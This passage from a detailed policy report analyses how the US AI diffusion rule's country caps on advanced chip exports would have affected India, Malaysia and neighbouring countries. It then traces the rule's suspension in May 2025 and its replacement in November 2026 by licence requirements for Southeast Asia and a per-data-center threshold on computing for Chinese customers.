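| None | August 2026 | First quarter of 2027 |
| Cap doubled to 1.58 billion TPP | August 2026 | First half of 2027 |
| Yotta validated | Late 2026 or early 2027 | First quarter of 2027 |

Doubling the cap would have made little difference. Under the high assumption, Yotta's August delivery would also have crossed the doubled cap, after about 17,300 of its 20,736 chips. Under the low assumption, AM Intelligence's order would have left 132 million TPP under the doubled cap, and Neysa's 9,000 chips would have used that up even if they were no more powerful than H100s.

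Validating Yotta would have removed its orders from the count and given India about half a year more under the cap on the high assumption, or less if the 10,000-chip cluster for the American customer arrived in 2026. It would have changed nothing on the low assumption, which already excludes Yotta's Blackwells. Validating AM Intelligence would have helped more on the low assumption, because the remaining purchases would have stayed well under the cap. Once validated, Yotta would also soon have reached its own limit, since its 2027 allowance would have covered at most about half of the chips it was preparing to order for that year.

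### Talks with Washington

Prime Minister Narendra Modi and President Trump launched the TRUST technology initiative in Washington on 13 February 2025 and promised to draw up a joint roadmap for AI infrastructure. Chaudhuri and Mohanty reported general agreement at the April meeting that the United States should revise the diffusion rule to fit the initiative. The participants wanted caps that reflected a country's population, its use of AI and its friendliness to the United States, but they accepted the case for stopping smuggling.

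The Commerce Department announced the rule's rescission three weeks after Chaudhuri and Mohanty published their account, before the talks had produced a higher cap for India. Indian buyers could keep importing chips without a licence, so India no longer needed the kind of deal on chip quantities that the Emirates negotiated. Takshashila's *What the Repeal of the US AI Diffusion Framework Means for India* called the framework a bad idea and cited its burdensome paperwork.

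Later promises were general. In a joint statement on trade in February 2026, the two governments said they would increase trade in graphics processors and other data-center goods but set no quantity. According to Deccan Chronicle's *US Assures India AI Access Won't Be Cut Off*, S. Krishnan, the top civil servant at India's IT ministry, later said the United States had assured India that it would not cut off access to AI technologies once it had provided them. He spoke at a summit of the State Department's Pax Silica initiative, and the American concerns he described were about AI models rather than chips.

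## The cap against plans in Malaysia and its neighbours

Harithas wrote that the rule would hit Malaysia hardest, ahead of India. Malaysian companies, like Indian ones, had been buying advanced chips without a licence, and the two countries had similar amounts of capacity planned for 2027. But American customers accounted for much of India's growth, while Malaysia had also attracted Chinese customers that could not legally import Nvidia's best chips into China.

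Most of the construction was in Johor, the Malaysian state across a narrow strait from Singapore. Singapore stopped approving new data centers in 2019, when existing ones were using 7% of its electricity, according to Fortune (2025), and developers moved to Malaysia for its cheap land and plentiful power. Johor had almost no data center capacity in 2020. By 2024 it had around 80% of the national total, according to AMRO's *Data Center Boom in Malaysia* (2026), a study by the body that monitors the economies of Southeast Asia, China, Japan and South Korea.

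### The forecast of 3.5 gigawatts

Using SemiAnalysis's database, Harithas forecast that Malaysia's data center capacity would grow from 100 MW in 2023 to about 3.5 GW by 2027. Nearly half of the 2027 capacity would be suitable for the newest Nvidia chips, with up to 130 kW per rack. Patel and colleagues used the same database but counted about 3 GW of computing capacity under construction, and argued that AI was the only possible use for so much in one place.

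The table converts both readings into TPP, using the power needs per chip from the estimates above. Patel and colleagues' figure covers only the power that reaches the computers, so the last row leaves out cooling.

| AI capacity in Malaysia by 2027 | Chips | TPP | Multiple of the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of 3.5 GW, all H100s | 1.25 million | 20 billion | 25 |
| Half of 3.5 GW, all GB200s | 875,000 | 35 billion | 44 |
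| Half of 3.5 GW, all GB300s | 848,000 | 51 billion | 64 |
| All of 3 GW, all GB300s | 1.6 million | 96 billion | 122 |

In the third row, a full cap would have covered 1.6% of the planned AI capacity and a doubled cap 3.1%. Even if developers had cancelled nine-tenths of their projects, Malaysia would still have had room for six caps' worth of chips. The forecast is also financially plausible. At $1 billion for a cluster that fills one cap, 848,000 GB300s would cost about $64 billion. Malaysia had attracted nearly $100 billion of data-center investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026), though that sum includes buildings and computers of every kind.

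### Capacity running by late 2026

Malaysia's growth was somewhat slower than the forecast. AMRO put the country's capacity at 0.86 to 1 GW at the end of 2025. The property company JLL estimated 1,025 MW for the same date and forecast about 2,100 MW a year later, according to NewPages' *Malaysia's data center capacity set to double by end-2026*. JLL also counted 1,500 MW under construction in Johor and 600 MW around Kuala Lumpur. If developers finished all of it by the end of 2027, Malaysia would have about 3.1 GW, not far below Harithas's figure. AMRO expected 3 to 4 GW only by 2029.

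Totals for earlier-stage projects are much less useful. In August 2026, TechRepublic's *Malaysia Data Center Growth Surges as Johor Capacity Tightens* (2026) reported a pipeline of 8,542 MW in Johor alone, while Stan (2026), in *Southeast Asia data centre investment to hit $35bn by 2031*, reported 6 GW for all of Southeast Asia. The figures come from different consultancies, which evidently disagree about what counts as a plan.

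Limited power and water will also stop some projects. By December 2024, data-center developers had applied for more than 11 GW of electricity, about 40% of Peninsular Malaysia's generating capacity. AMRO reported that Johor turned down around 30% of applications between June and October 2024, mostly because operators had not shown that they would use resources sustainably. The country's first protests against a data center then took place in Johor, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia's resource anxiety tests Asia's fastest data centre build-out* (2026).

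Even so, a single campus had already exceeded the cap. Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya* covers a Johor site run by DayOne, a Singapore-based developer. Epoch AI estimated that the buildings it tracks there held 34,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024, 282,000 in January 2026 and 584,000 by October, when they had 473 MW of power for computers. Measured by 8-bit speed, the increase of 550,000 since 2024 equals 11 country caps. If the new chips are all B300s, as Epoch AI's account suggests, their higher 4-bit rating would raise that figure to more than 16 caps.

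Epoch AI based its figure largely on satellite images, cooling equipment and company statements, so the figure would be too high if some of the halls were half empty. The new chips would fit under the cap only if the figure were more than ten times too high.

### Who would have owned the chips

Epoch AI lists the owner of the Nusajaya chips as unknown, which is the main reason the cap's effect on Malaysia is hard to judge. According to BeBeez, Bridge Data Centres operated 32% of the country's built capacity in December 2024, DayOne 29% and the Australian company AirTrunk 13%. But these companies mainly rent out space, and how the rule applied depended on who owned and operated the chips.

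DayOne's finances are consistent with tenants bringing their own hardware. *DayOne doubles Johor data center financing to MYR30 billion* (Hsiao, 2026) reported bank financing of about $7.3 billion for the company's expansion in Johor. Epoch AI puts the cost of the Nusajaya buildings and their equipment at $17.9 billion, so someone else probably paid for most of the chips.

| Owner of the chips | Examples | Treatment under the rule |
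|---|---|---|
| Chinese companies | ByteDance, Tencent | Presumption of denial, even with room under the cap |
| American cloud companies | Microsoft, Google | Outside the cap if validated, up to 7% of their worldwide computing power |
| Malaysian companies | YTL | Ordinary licences under the cap, or national validation |
| Companies from other capped countries | Sea, of Singapore | Ordinary licences under the cap, or national validation |

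#### American cloud companies

Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle had together invested $23.3 billion in Malaysia, according to Mallesons' *Navigating data centre opportunities across APAC*. Validation would have taken their chips out of the country's count, but the 7% limit was an obstacle for two of them. Patel and colleagues found that Microsoft's Malaysian plans would bring it up to the limit, so it could not have taken over space that other tenants gave up.

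Oracle planned to invest $6.5 billion in Malaysia. Spending all of it on GB300 clusters would have bought about 84,500 chips, and Oracle would have needed 4.6 million H100-equivalents worldwide to keep them within the 7% limit. That is close to what Google, which owns much more computing power than Oracle, had at the end of 2025. Oracle might have done better with a national authorization for Malaysia, which companies from Tier 1 could also seek. The 2027 allowance under that authorization was 84,400 GB300s, almost exactly the number Oracle could have bought.

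The five largest American owners of AI chips together could have placed about 540 MW of GB300s in Malaysia at the end of 2025. If world computing power had kept growing at its recent pace, their combined limit would have passed 3 GW by the end of 2027, more than Malaysia was expected to need for AI. But each company could have used its full 7% in only three capped countries, and India and the Emirates were competing for the same investment.

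Whether the cap applied to OpenAI's plans in Malaysia could have depended on who owned the chips. *OpenAI Expands in Malaysia* (Gonzales, 2026) reported that OpenAI would be an anchor customer at two planned data centers belonging to Firmus, an Australian company, with Nvidia's Rubin chips. If Firmus owned the chips, having an American customer would not have exempted them from the cap. Firmus could have sought validation itself, and a national authorization would have covered 25,000 to 36,000 Rubins in 2027, depending on which speed BIS counted.

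#### YTL and other local buyers

YTL, a Malaysian conglomerate, had a $4.3 billion partnership with Nvidia to build supercomputers and cloud services, and was planning a 500 MW campus in Johor. If YTL had spent the full $4.3 billion on GB300 clusters, it would have bought a little over four times Malaysia's cap. With ordinary licences, it could have filled about 5% of the campus before using up the cap.

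National validation would have let YTL run about 174 MW of GB300s in 2027, roughly a third of the campus. It could have rented the rest to validated American companies. Its rental business was therefore fairly safe if it could find such tenants, but its own cloud service depended on getting national validation.

Other buyers would also have drawn on Malaysia's cap. DC Byte, a data-center research company, says developers in Johor build to order for regional technology companies such as ByteDance and Sea, the Singaporean owner of the shopping site Shopee. Sea's chips in Johor would probably have counted against the cap.

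#### ByteDance and its suppliers

Harithas expected ByteDance, the Chinese parent of TikTok, to lease 628 MW in Malaysia by 2027. DayOne was adding 415 MW by 2026, much of it for ByteDance, so the two figures overlap. The cap would have been irrelevant if ByteDance had wanted to install its own advanced chips in this space, because its Chinese ownership meant it had needed a US licence since October 2023, and BIS would normally have refused one. BIS (2026) confirmed in its guidance of 31 May that this requirement predated the diffusion rule and was still in force.

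ByteDance could instead rent chips from another company. In March 2026, Reuters cited a Wall Street Journal report that ByteDance was working with Aolani Cloud, a Southeast Asian company, to deploy about 36,000 B200s in Malaysia. At 36,000 TPP each, they total 1.3 billion TPP, or 1.6 times the cap. The order was for about 500 systems, which suggests racks of 72 chips and therefore GB200s. That would raise the total to 1.8 times the cap.

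Under the diffusion rule, Aolani could have received at most 55% to 61% of this order through ordinary licences, even with no other buyer in Malaysia. It could have received the whole order if it had been validated. The rule did not bar validated companies from having Chinese customers, but a company that depended on one would have found it harder to get validated. Aolani also had only about $100 million of hardware, so it had little experience of operating at this scale.

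Tom's Hardware reported that Aolani had been leasing H100 servers to ByteDance since February 2025. Patel and colleagues expected shipments after 13 January 2025 to count against the country caps, which would include any servers that arrived in February. However, the regulation's wording covered only chips that BIS had licensed.

Aolani could also have used up Malaysia's allowance with chips for ByteDance before YTL or a Malaysian university placed an order, unless BIS found a particular reason to refuse Aolani a licence.

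#### The mix as a whole

Nobody has published a full breakdown of Malaysia's planned capacity by chip owner, but a rough calculation shows that a small share of it could have filled the cap. Suppose half of the 3.5 GW was for AI, ByteDance's leases took up 628 MW of that half, and validated American companies filled nine-tenths of the remaining 1,122 MW. Everyone else would have had 112 MW, enough for about four caps' worth of GB300s. Those buyers would have fit within the cap only if the American share had been at least 97.6%.

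The cap would therefore almost certainly have limited chip imports to Malaysia, mostly those of cloud companies without validated status. The country's data centre landlords stood to lose more if Chinese tenants could no longer get chips from such companies and Microsoft and Oracle had no room to replace them. Harithas expected Australia, a Tier 1 country with about 3 GW planned, to gain much of the demand that left Southeast Asia.

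### Singapore

Nvidia's billing figures overstate Singapore's size as a market for AI chips. In the financial year that ended in January 2025, customers billed in Singapore provided 18% of Nvidia's revenue, but products shipped there provided less than 2%, because many international companies handle their invoices in Singapore and take delivery elsewhere. BIS would have counted chips by destination, so a server billed in Singapore and installed in Johor would have counted against Malaysia's cap.

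Shipments to Singapore made up two percent of Nvidia's revenue that year, or about $2.6 billion, twice the price of all the H100s the cap allowed. Some of these shipments were gaming cards and other products outside the cap, and most came in 2024, before BIS began counting. Even so, similar purchases over the next three years could have brought Singapore close to its limit.

The shortage of electricity kept Singapore's plans small. After the moratorium, the government allocated 80 MW to four new data centers in 2023 and in 2024 promised at least another 300 MW. Companies without validation would have used up the cap by filling 9% of the 300 MW with their own GB300s. Harithas expected growth to come partly from replacing old facilities. This could also have brought in new chips, so the cap might have become binding by 2027 even with little construction.

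Singapore's companies could build nearby instead. In Nikkei Asia's *Malaysia's data center boom*, a Castrol executive called Johor, Singapore and the neighbouring Indonesian island of Batam the industry's "golden triangle" in Asia. Malaysia, Singapore and Indonesia each had their own cap. Together the three caps would have allowed about 150,000 H100s, or 82 MW of GB300s, in what developers treated as a single market.

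### Indonesia, Thailand and Vietnam

Indonesia had more land and power than Singapore but far less construction under way than Malaysia. The developer BDx had finished the first phase of a campus in West Java that could grow to 500 MW, with up to 120 kW per rack. Unvalidated tenants would have reached the cap by filling about 5% of the full campus with GB300s. Tom's Hardware reported that ByteDance was also considering a cluster of more than 7,000 B200s in Indonesia. That cluster would have used about a third of the cap if a supplier like Aolani had owned it.

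Tencent, another Chinese company, had promised $500 million for its third Indonesian data center by 2030. Tencent's purchases of advanced chips would have faced a presumption of denial. Indonesia's cap would therefore have been binding only if the BDx campus, or one like it, had filled quickly with customers that were neither Chinese nor validated.

Harithas does not mention Thailand or Vietnam when discussing the countries the rule would hurt most. AMRO describes their policies on data-center investment as more fragmented than Malaysia's, which would tend to slow large projects. A 27 MW cluster of GB300s could have filled either country's cap, but American cloud companies could have built more than that under validation. The Nation's *US AI chip rules for 5 countries due Nov 19* (2026) similarly predicted that later US controls would favour American cloud companies in Thailand, because these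 companies could qualify for exemptions that other operators lacked.

### Diversion and the limits of a quota

BIS had more reason to worry about diversion in Southeast Asia than in most capped regions. Smugglers could ship chips on to China, and Chinese companies could also use chips located in Johor. Prosecutors have brought several cases over suspected smuggling. In February 2025, Singapore charged three men with fraud for allegedly deceiving suppliers about who would use their servers. The servers, which may have contained Nvidia chips, had gone on to Malaysia. In November 2025, US prosecutors charged four people with sending Nvidia chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand.

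The American indictment described completed shipments of 400 A100s, which total about 2 million TPP, or 0.25% of a country cap. Under the small-order exemption, a single buyer could have imported thirteen times as much in a year. Patel and colleagues thought smugglers who worked in small quantities would continue under the rule, although they would leave more records.

In November 2026, BIS imposed a licence requirement on Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand, citing diversion, according to Morrison Foerster. The Star reported in *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports* (2026) that Malaysia was still investigating alleged re-exports. The criminal cases and the American decision are good evidence that smugglers used these routes, but they don't establish how many chips passed through.

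There is more evidence that Chinese companies use AI chips on a large scale inside Malaysia. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) cited a New York Times report that the company Speedmatrix had operated Nvidia chips for China's Alibaba at a YTL data center in Johor. Aolani's deal with ByteDance was larger than an entire country's cap, and Nvidia had not objected to it.

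A national limit would have worked better against rented clusters of this size than against smuggling, because a supplier without validation would have run out of licences. Officials would not have had to work out which buyers were hiding a Chinese customer. But a cap could restrict only the total, so Chinese companies could have rented all 49,901 H100-equivalents and then rented more from validated American companies. Patel and colleagues argued that BIS had deliberately left Chinese companies free to rent from American ones, because Washington could easily cut off a Chinese company that depended on American clouds.

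The worldwide licence requirement was probably more useful against smuggling than the country cap. It would have forced the seller of a large order to name the buyer and given BIS a chance to refuse. The cap would mainly have prevented the build-up of very large stocks, which smugglers dealing in a few hundred chips at a time did not need.

### How governments responded

On 14 July 2025, two months after Washington dropped the diffusion rule, Malaysia's trade ministry began to require a permit for exporting high-performance American AI chips or moving them through the country. Companies had to notify the authorities at least 30 days in advance. The United States already restricted such shipments to China, but the new requirement gave Malaysian officials grounds under their own law to stop them.

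The permit covered chips leaving Malaysia, whereas the cap would have limited chips coming in. The permit did not stop a Chinese company from renting a cluster in Johor. If the diffusion rule had still been in force, Malaysia could have offered the permit as part of its government assurances, but even a doubled cap would have been tiny compared with its plans.

Malaysia became more active against chip smuggling as pressure from Washington grew in late 2026. It was working with Singapore and the United States on the problem, according to *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026). Alhadjri and Zain (2026) reported in *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister* that a deputy minister told parliament the government would review AI chip shipments with help from customs and enforcement agencies.

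Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said data centers should comply with the new American restrictions, but asked Washington to clarify how they applied to services for third parties. Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) reported that the government would notify 117 approved data-center projects once it had the official requirements. After the United States blacklisted companies in Malaysia, the government began preparing an advisory for data-center operators.

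Ang (2026) reports in *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’* that Singapore defended its reputation as a "trusted international business hub". A spokesperson said the government did not condone companies using their links with Singapore to evade other countries' laws, and was discussing the details of the new measure with US authorities.

Investors had more immediate worries. Malaysia attracted 123.5 billion ringgit (about $30 billion) in data-center and cloud investment in the first nine months of 2026, according to *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026). But by mid-November, bankers told Teoh that about half of all financing deals for upcoming Malaysian data centers had stalled. Projects that relied on Chinese demand were most at risk.

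## How the caps were suspended and then repealed

In May 2025, BIS announced that it would not enforce the diffusion rule, and in November 2026 it removed most of the rule from the Code of Federal Regulations. The cap of 790 million TPP remained law during the 18 months in between, but BIS did not apply it.

### The announcement of May 2025

BIS published *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) on 13 May, two days before exporters were due to comply with the rule. Jeffery Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, had instructed enforcement officials not to enforce it. BIS argued that the rule would have stifled innovation, burdened companies and harmed relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". It promised a regulation to formalize the rescission and a replacement rule, but gave no date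 for either.

A press release cannot change the text of a regulation, and Commerce was inconsistent about what this one did. Commerce "announced" a rescission in the web version but "initiated" one in a PDF dated a day earlier. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, notes the difference in its legal decision *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026). Commerce told GAO in January 2026 that it had only begun the rescission process, and that the rule would stay in the Code of Federal Regulations until it finished.

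In June 2026, the eCFR still contained the cap, the policy of denial above it, and the option of doubling it. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) had meanwhile amended a neighbouring paragraph, replacing the presumption of denial for some chips going to China and Macau with case-by-case review. The change covered chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200 met both conditions, but the B200, with a TPP of 36,000, did not.

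On paper, this widened the gap between Chinese buyers and buyers in a country that had used up its cap, who would still have faced a policy of denial. In practice, a company in a country such as Portugal could buy H200s without a licence. Security requirements were still holding up shipments to China in March 2026, according to Alper and Nellis of Reuters.

### What exporters could rely on

The law firm Baker McKenzie explained that the announcement put exporters back under the 2023 rules for most sales. A seller could ship any number of chips to an Indian or Polish company without a licence, but still needed one to ship them to Saudi Arabia.

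Some legal risk remained. Pillsbury advised companies to keep checking their sales against the diffusion rule, because the government has five years to bring a case under the export control law. A later administration could in theory have pursued a shipment made in June 2025 until June 2030. General Prohibition 10, which bars anyone from knowingly dealing in illegally exported goods, could also have exposed other companies, such as a data center that bought unlicensed chips or a contractor that serviced them.

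A prosecution would have been hard to justify after BIS had publicly said it would not enforce the rule. Pillsbury acknowledged that companies could argue they had relied on the press release. The risk of later enforcement mattered most to companies planning expensive data centers, since the government could change well within the buildings' working lives.

In November 2025, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked GAO whether the announcement fell under the Congressional Review Act, which requires agencies to submit new rules to Congress before they take effect and allows Congress to overturn them by vote. Commerce replied that it had merely told the public how it would use its enforcement discretion.

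On 12 May 2026, GAO agreed with Commerce that the planned repeal was not ready for review because it was not yet final. But it found that the decision not to enforce the diffusion rule counted as a rule that Commerce should have sent to Congress, because that decision was final, applied to every exporter and came with no procedure for reconsidering it. GAO also noted that the diffusion rule was still legally in effect.

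GAO had the stronger argument, because BIS had excused everyone in advance from an entire set of requirements. That goes beyond the choices officials always have to make about which violations to pursue. But the decision had little practical effect, since GAO cannot make BIS prosecute anyone. Baker McKenzie told exporters that the decision did not change the status quo.

### The dispute over Chinese companies abroad

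Suspending the rule raised doubts about whether Chinese-owned companies in Malaysia or Singapore still needed a licence for advanced chips, because BIS had changed where it put an older requirement.

BIS introduced the requirement for Chinese-owned companies abroad in § 744.23 of the regulations, effective 17 November 2023. In January 2025, it moved the requirement for the most powerful chips to § 742.6, as part of the diffusion rule's worldwide licence requirement. When BIS stopped enforcing that rule four months later, a seller could conclude that § 744.23 no longer covered these chips and that the requirement in § 742.6 was suspended.

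An unsigned paper dated 29 May 2026 warned that "the floodgates have quietly opened", according to Freifeld and Potkin of Reuters. BIS replied two days later with its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). It maintained that its decision not to enforce the diffusion rule had never covered this older license requirement.

Critics thought BIS was closing a gap it had created. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, blamed Commerce for failing to clarify in 2025 whether the requirement was still in force. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, said on social media that Chinese companies had been buying Nvidia's Blackwell chips, "very likely at scale". Trump administration officials disagreed among themselves about whether the gap had existed, according to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026), which cited Bloomberg.

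BIS was right that the licence requirement remained in the Code of Federal Regulations, so a seller who shipped without a licence took a legal risk. But a seller could reasonably have been confused, as the critics argued, because the May 2025 announcement made no exception for Chinese companies and BIS took more than a year to state one.

There is much less evidence about how many chips Chinese companies bought this way. An unnamed chip industry source told Freifeld and Potkin that the number was in the hundreds of thousands. Even 200,000 B200s would equal nine country caps. But an Nvidia official said the company could not have made such shipments because Commerce had sent it a letter requiring a licence for them. The letter would have stopped Nvidia's direct sales, but perhaps not sales by distributors or server makers that had received no letter. FDD pointed to a surge in orders from Southeast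 Asia, but many other customers were also building data centers there.

The guidance let "bona fide operators" of data centers keep using chips they already had until further notice. Future sellers faced a stricter standard than in 2023, according to Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports*. A seller broke § 744.23 only if it knew about the Chinese parent company, but it could be liable under § 742.6 without knowing. BIS was thus relying on the diffusion rule's wording for Chinese companies while declining to enforce the same paragraph for everyone else.

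### The draft of March 2026

By then, BIS had tried and failed to produce a replacement. In late February 2026 it sent a draft to other agencies for comment. Bloomberg Government's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (2026) reported that companies would need US permission for nearly all exports of AI chips. The document that Alper and Nellis saw set stricter conditions for larger installations.

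| Size of installation | Reported condition | Equivalent in country caps, if the chips were GB300s |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 1,000 chips | Possible exemption if the seller monitored the chips and the buyer used software to prevent clustering | Less than 0.08 |
| Up to 100,000 chips | Assurances between governments | Up to 7.6 |
| Up to 200,000 chips | Possible visits by US export control officials | Up to 15 |
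| 200,000 chips or more | Foreign investment in US AI data centers, or security guarantees | 15 or more |

The last column uses GB300s because Tom's Hardware stated the largest threshold as a number of those chips. None of the reported thresholds set a fixed limit on a country's total. A Malaysian company could have asked for ten times the old cap if its government gave the assurances the US government wanted, and its order would not have reduced the number of chips other companies could buy.

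The draft was stricter on Tier 1 countries than the diffusion rule was, because it made no general exception for close allies. Saif Khan, a former Biden administration official at the Institute for Progress, thought it could help stop chips from being diverted to China. But he called the licence requirements "overly broad" and feared officials would use them as leverage in negotiations with allies.

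Commerce denied that its new rules would resemble Biden's "burdensome, overreaching, and disastrous" framework, and said it wanted to formalize the approach it had taken with Saudi Arabia and the Emirates. The denial was only partly convincing, because although the draft had no country caps, it would have required licences almost everywhere and allowed more chips for countries whose governments made promises, as the diffusion rule did. The biggest change was to let Washington also ask for investment, which does nothing to keep chips out of China.

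Commerce withdrew the draft on 13 March without giving a reason (Freifeld, *US Commerce Department withdraws planned rule on AI chip exports*, 2026). An administration official called the discussions preliminary (Bloomberg Government, *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits*, 2026). The old caps therefore stayed in the Code for another eight months.

### The repeal of November 2026

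BIS issued *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) as an interim final rule, the same kind of regulation that had created the caps, and it took effect on 19 November. The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to BIS's press release (2026). The Treasury had not been among the departments assigned to review the caps each year.

The new rule repealed the worldwide licence requirement and most of what BIS had built on it, including the control on model weights. Morrison Foerster named two parts that survived: the exemption for companies that make or store AI hardware, and the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule, which BIS needed for its new controls on Southeast Asia.

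No numerical limit per country survived. The cap had told BIS how to decide applications under the worldwide requirement, and BIS repealed that requirement without setting another quota. Whether a formerly capped country needs a licence now depends on which of three groups it falls into:

- BIS restored the requirement for Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. These include Saudi Arabia and much of the Middle East and Central Asia.
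- It added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because it saw a higher risk of diversion there.
- Other countries generally need no licence, and the commerce secretary can add to the list after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser.

| Formerly capped country | Does a locally owned company need a licence for advanced chips? |
|---|---|
| India, Poland, Portugal, Switzerland | Generally no |
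| Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand, Brazil | Yes |
| Saudi Arabia | Yes |
| United Arab Emirates | Not if it is an approved buyer, such as G42 until April 2027; otherwise yes |

In the five added countries, companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the seller meets reporting requirements. Microsoft can therefore receive chips in Johor without a licence, but YTL needs one. The exemption has no equivalent of the 7% limit on universally validated companies.

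### A limit on Chinese customers

The new rule sets a threshold of 12 million TPP, which applies to data centers rather than countries. A seller needs a licence if it knows that a data center will provide more than this much computing power to companies based in China or another arms-embargoed country, or to their subsidiaries. The threshold equals about 758 H100s or 200 GB300s, which is 1.5% of the old country cap. An operator cannot avoid it by splitting a cluster among several buildings that are networked to work as one.

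BIS had left this kind of business alone for years. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that BIS took the position in 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export. The new rule largely gets around that position by controlling the chips used to provide the service. It also covers a data center that takes on a large Chinese customer after the chips arrive.

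This rule addresses the rented clusters in Malaysia much more directly than the cap did. A supplier that rents tens of thousands of chips to ByteDance now needs a licence even in a country where ordinary purchases are unrestricted, and BIS reviews each case individually. But the rule exempts "commercial recommender systems", which choose what to show users of shopping sites and social media. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, could argue that it uses some of its rented chips for such systems.

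Data centers already serving such customers have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. BIS is taking comments until 19 January and could still change the rule. Morrison Foerster expected companies to raise concerns about the threshold and how BIS adds up linked data centers. The firm also called some of the agency's claims about the legality of earlier deployments "contestable".

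### The same order under both approaches

Suppose a locally owned company with no Chinese parent or customers wants 60,000 H100s for one data center. The company is not a validated end user, and nobody else has used any of its country's cap. The order totals 950 million TPP, or 1.2 times the cap.

| Country | Diffusion rule, if BIS had enforced it | From May 2025 until the repeal | Since 19 November 2026 |
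|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | Licence needed; room for 49,901 chips | No licence in practice | Licence needed; no country cap |
| India | Licence needed; room for 49,901 chips | No licence in practice | No licence needed |
| Saudi Arabia | Licence needed; room for 49,901 chips | Licence needed; no country cap | Licence needed; no country cap |

Under the diffusion rule, each of the three companies' 60,000 chips would have exceeded the limit by about 10,100. A doubled cap would have covered all of them, as would national validation from late 2025. Today only the Indian company can buy all 60,000 without US government approval.

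The Malaysian company can now apply for the whole order, but it no longer has the presumption of approval for the first 49,901 chips, so it may not be better off than it would have been under the cap. A Saudi company would also have to negotiate how large an order is acceptable. Humain's approval in November 2025 covered more than twice as much TPP as this order, but it does not entitle another Saudi company to the same amount.

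Small Malaysian buyers may have lost more from the repeal. Under the diffusion rule's small-order exemption, a university in Kuala Lumpur could have bought up to 1,699 H100s a year without a licence. BIS appears to have repealed that exemption along with the rest of the rule, so the university would now need a licence for a much smaller cluster unless another exception applied.

The buyer's nationality also matters more in Malaysia than in Saudi Arabia. An American company could buy the same 60,000 chips in Johor without a licence but would have to apply for one in Riyadh, because the exemption for American companies covers only the five added countries. If the Indian company rented the entire cluster to ByteDance to train models and the seller knew about it, the seller would need a licence, because the cluster would exceed the new threshold 79 times over.
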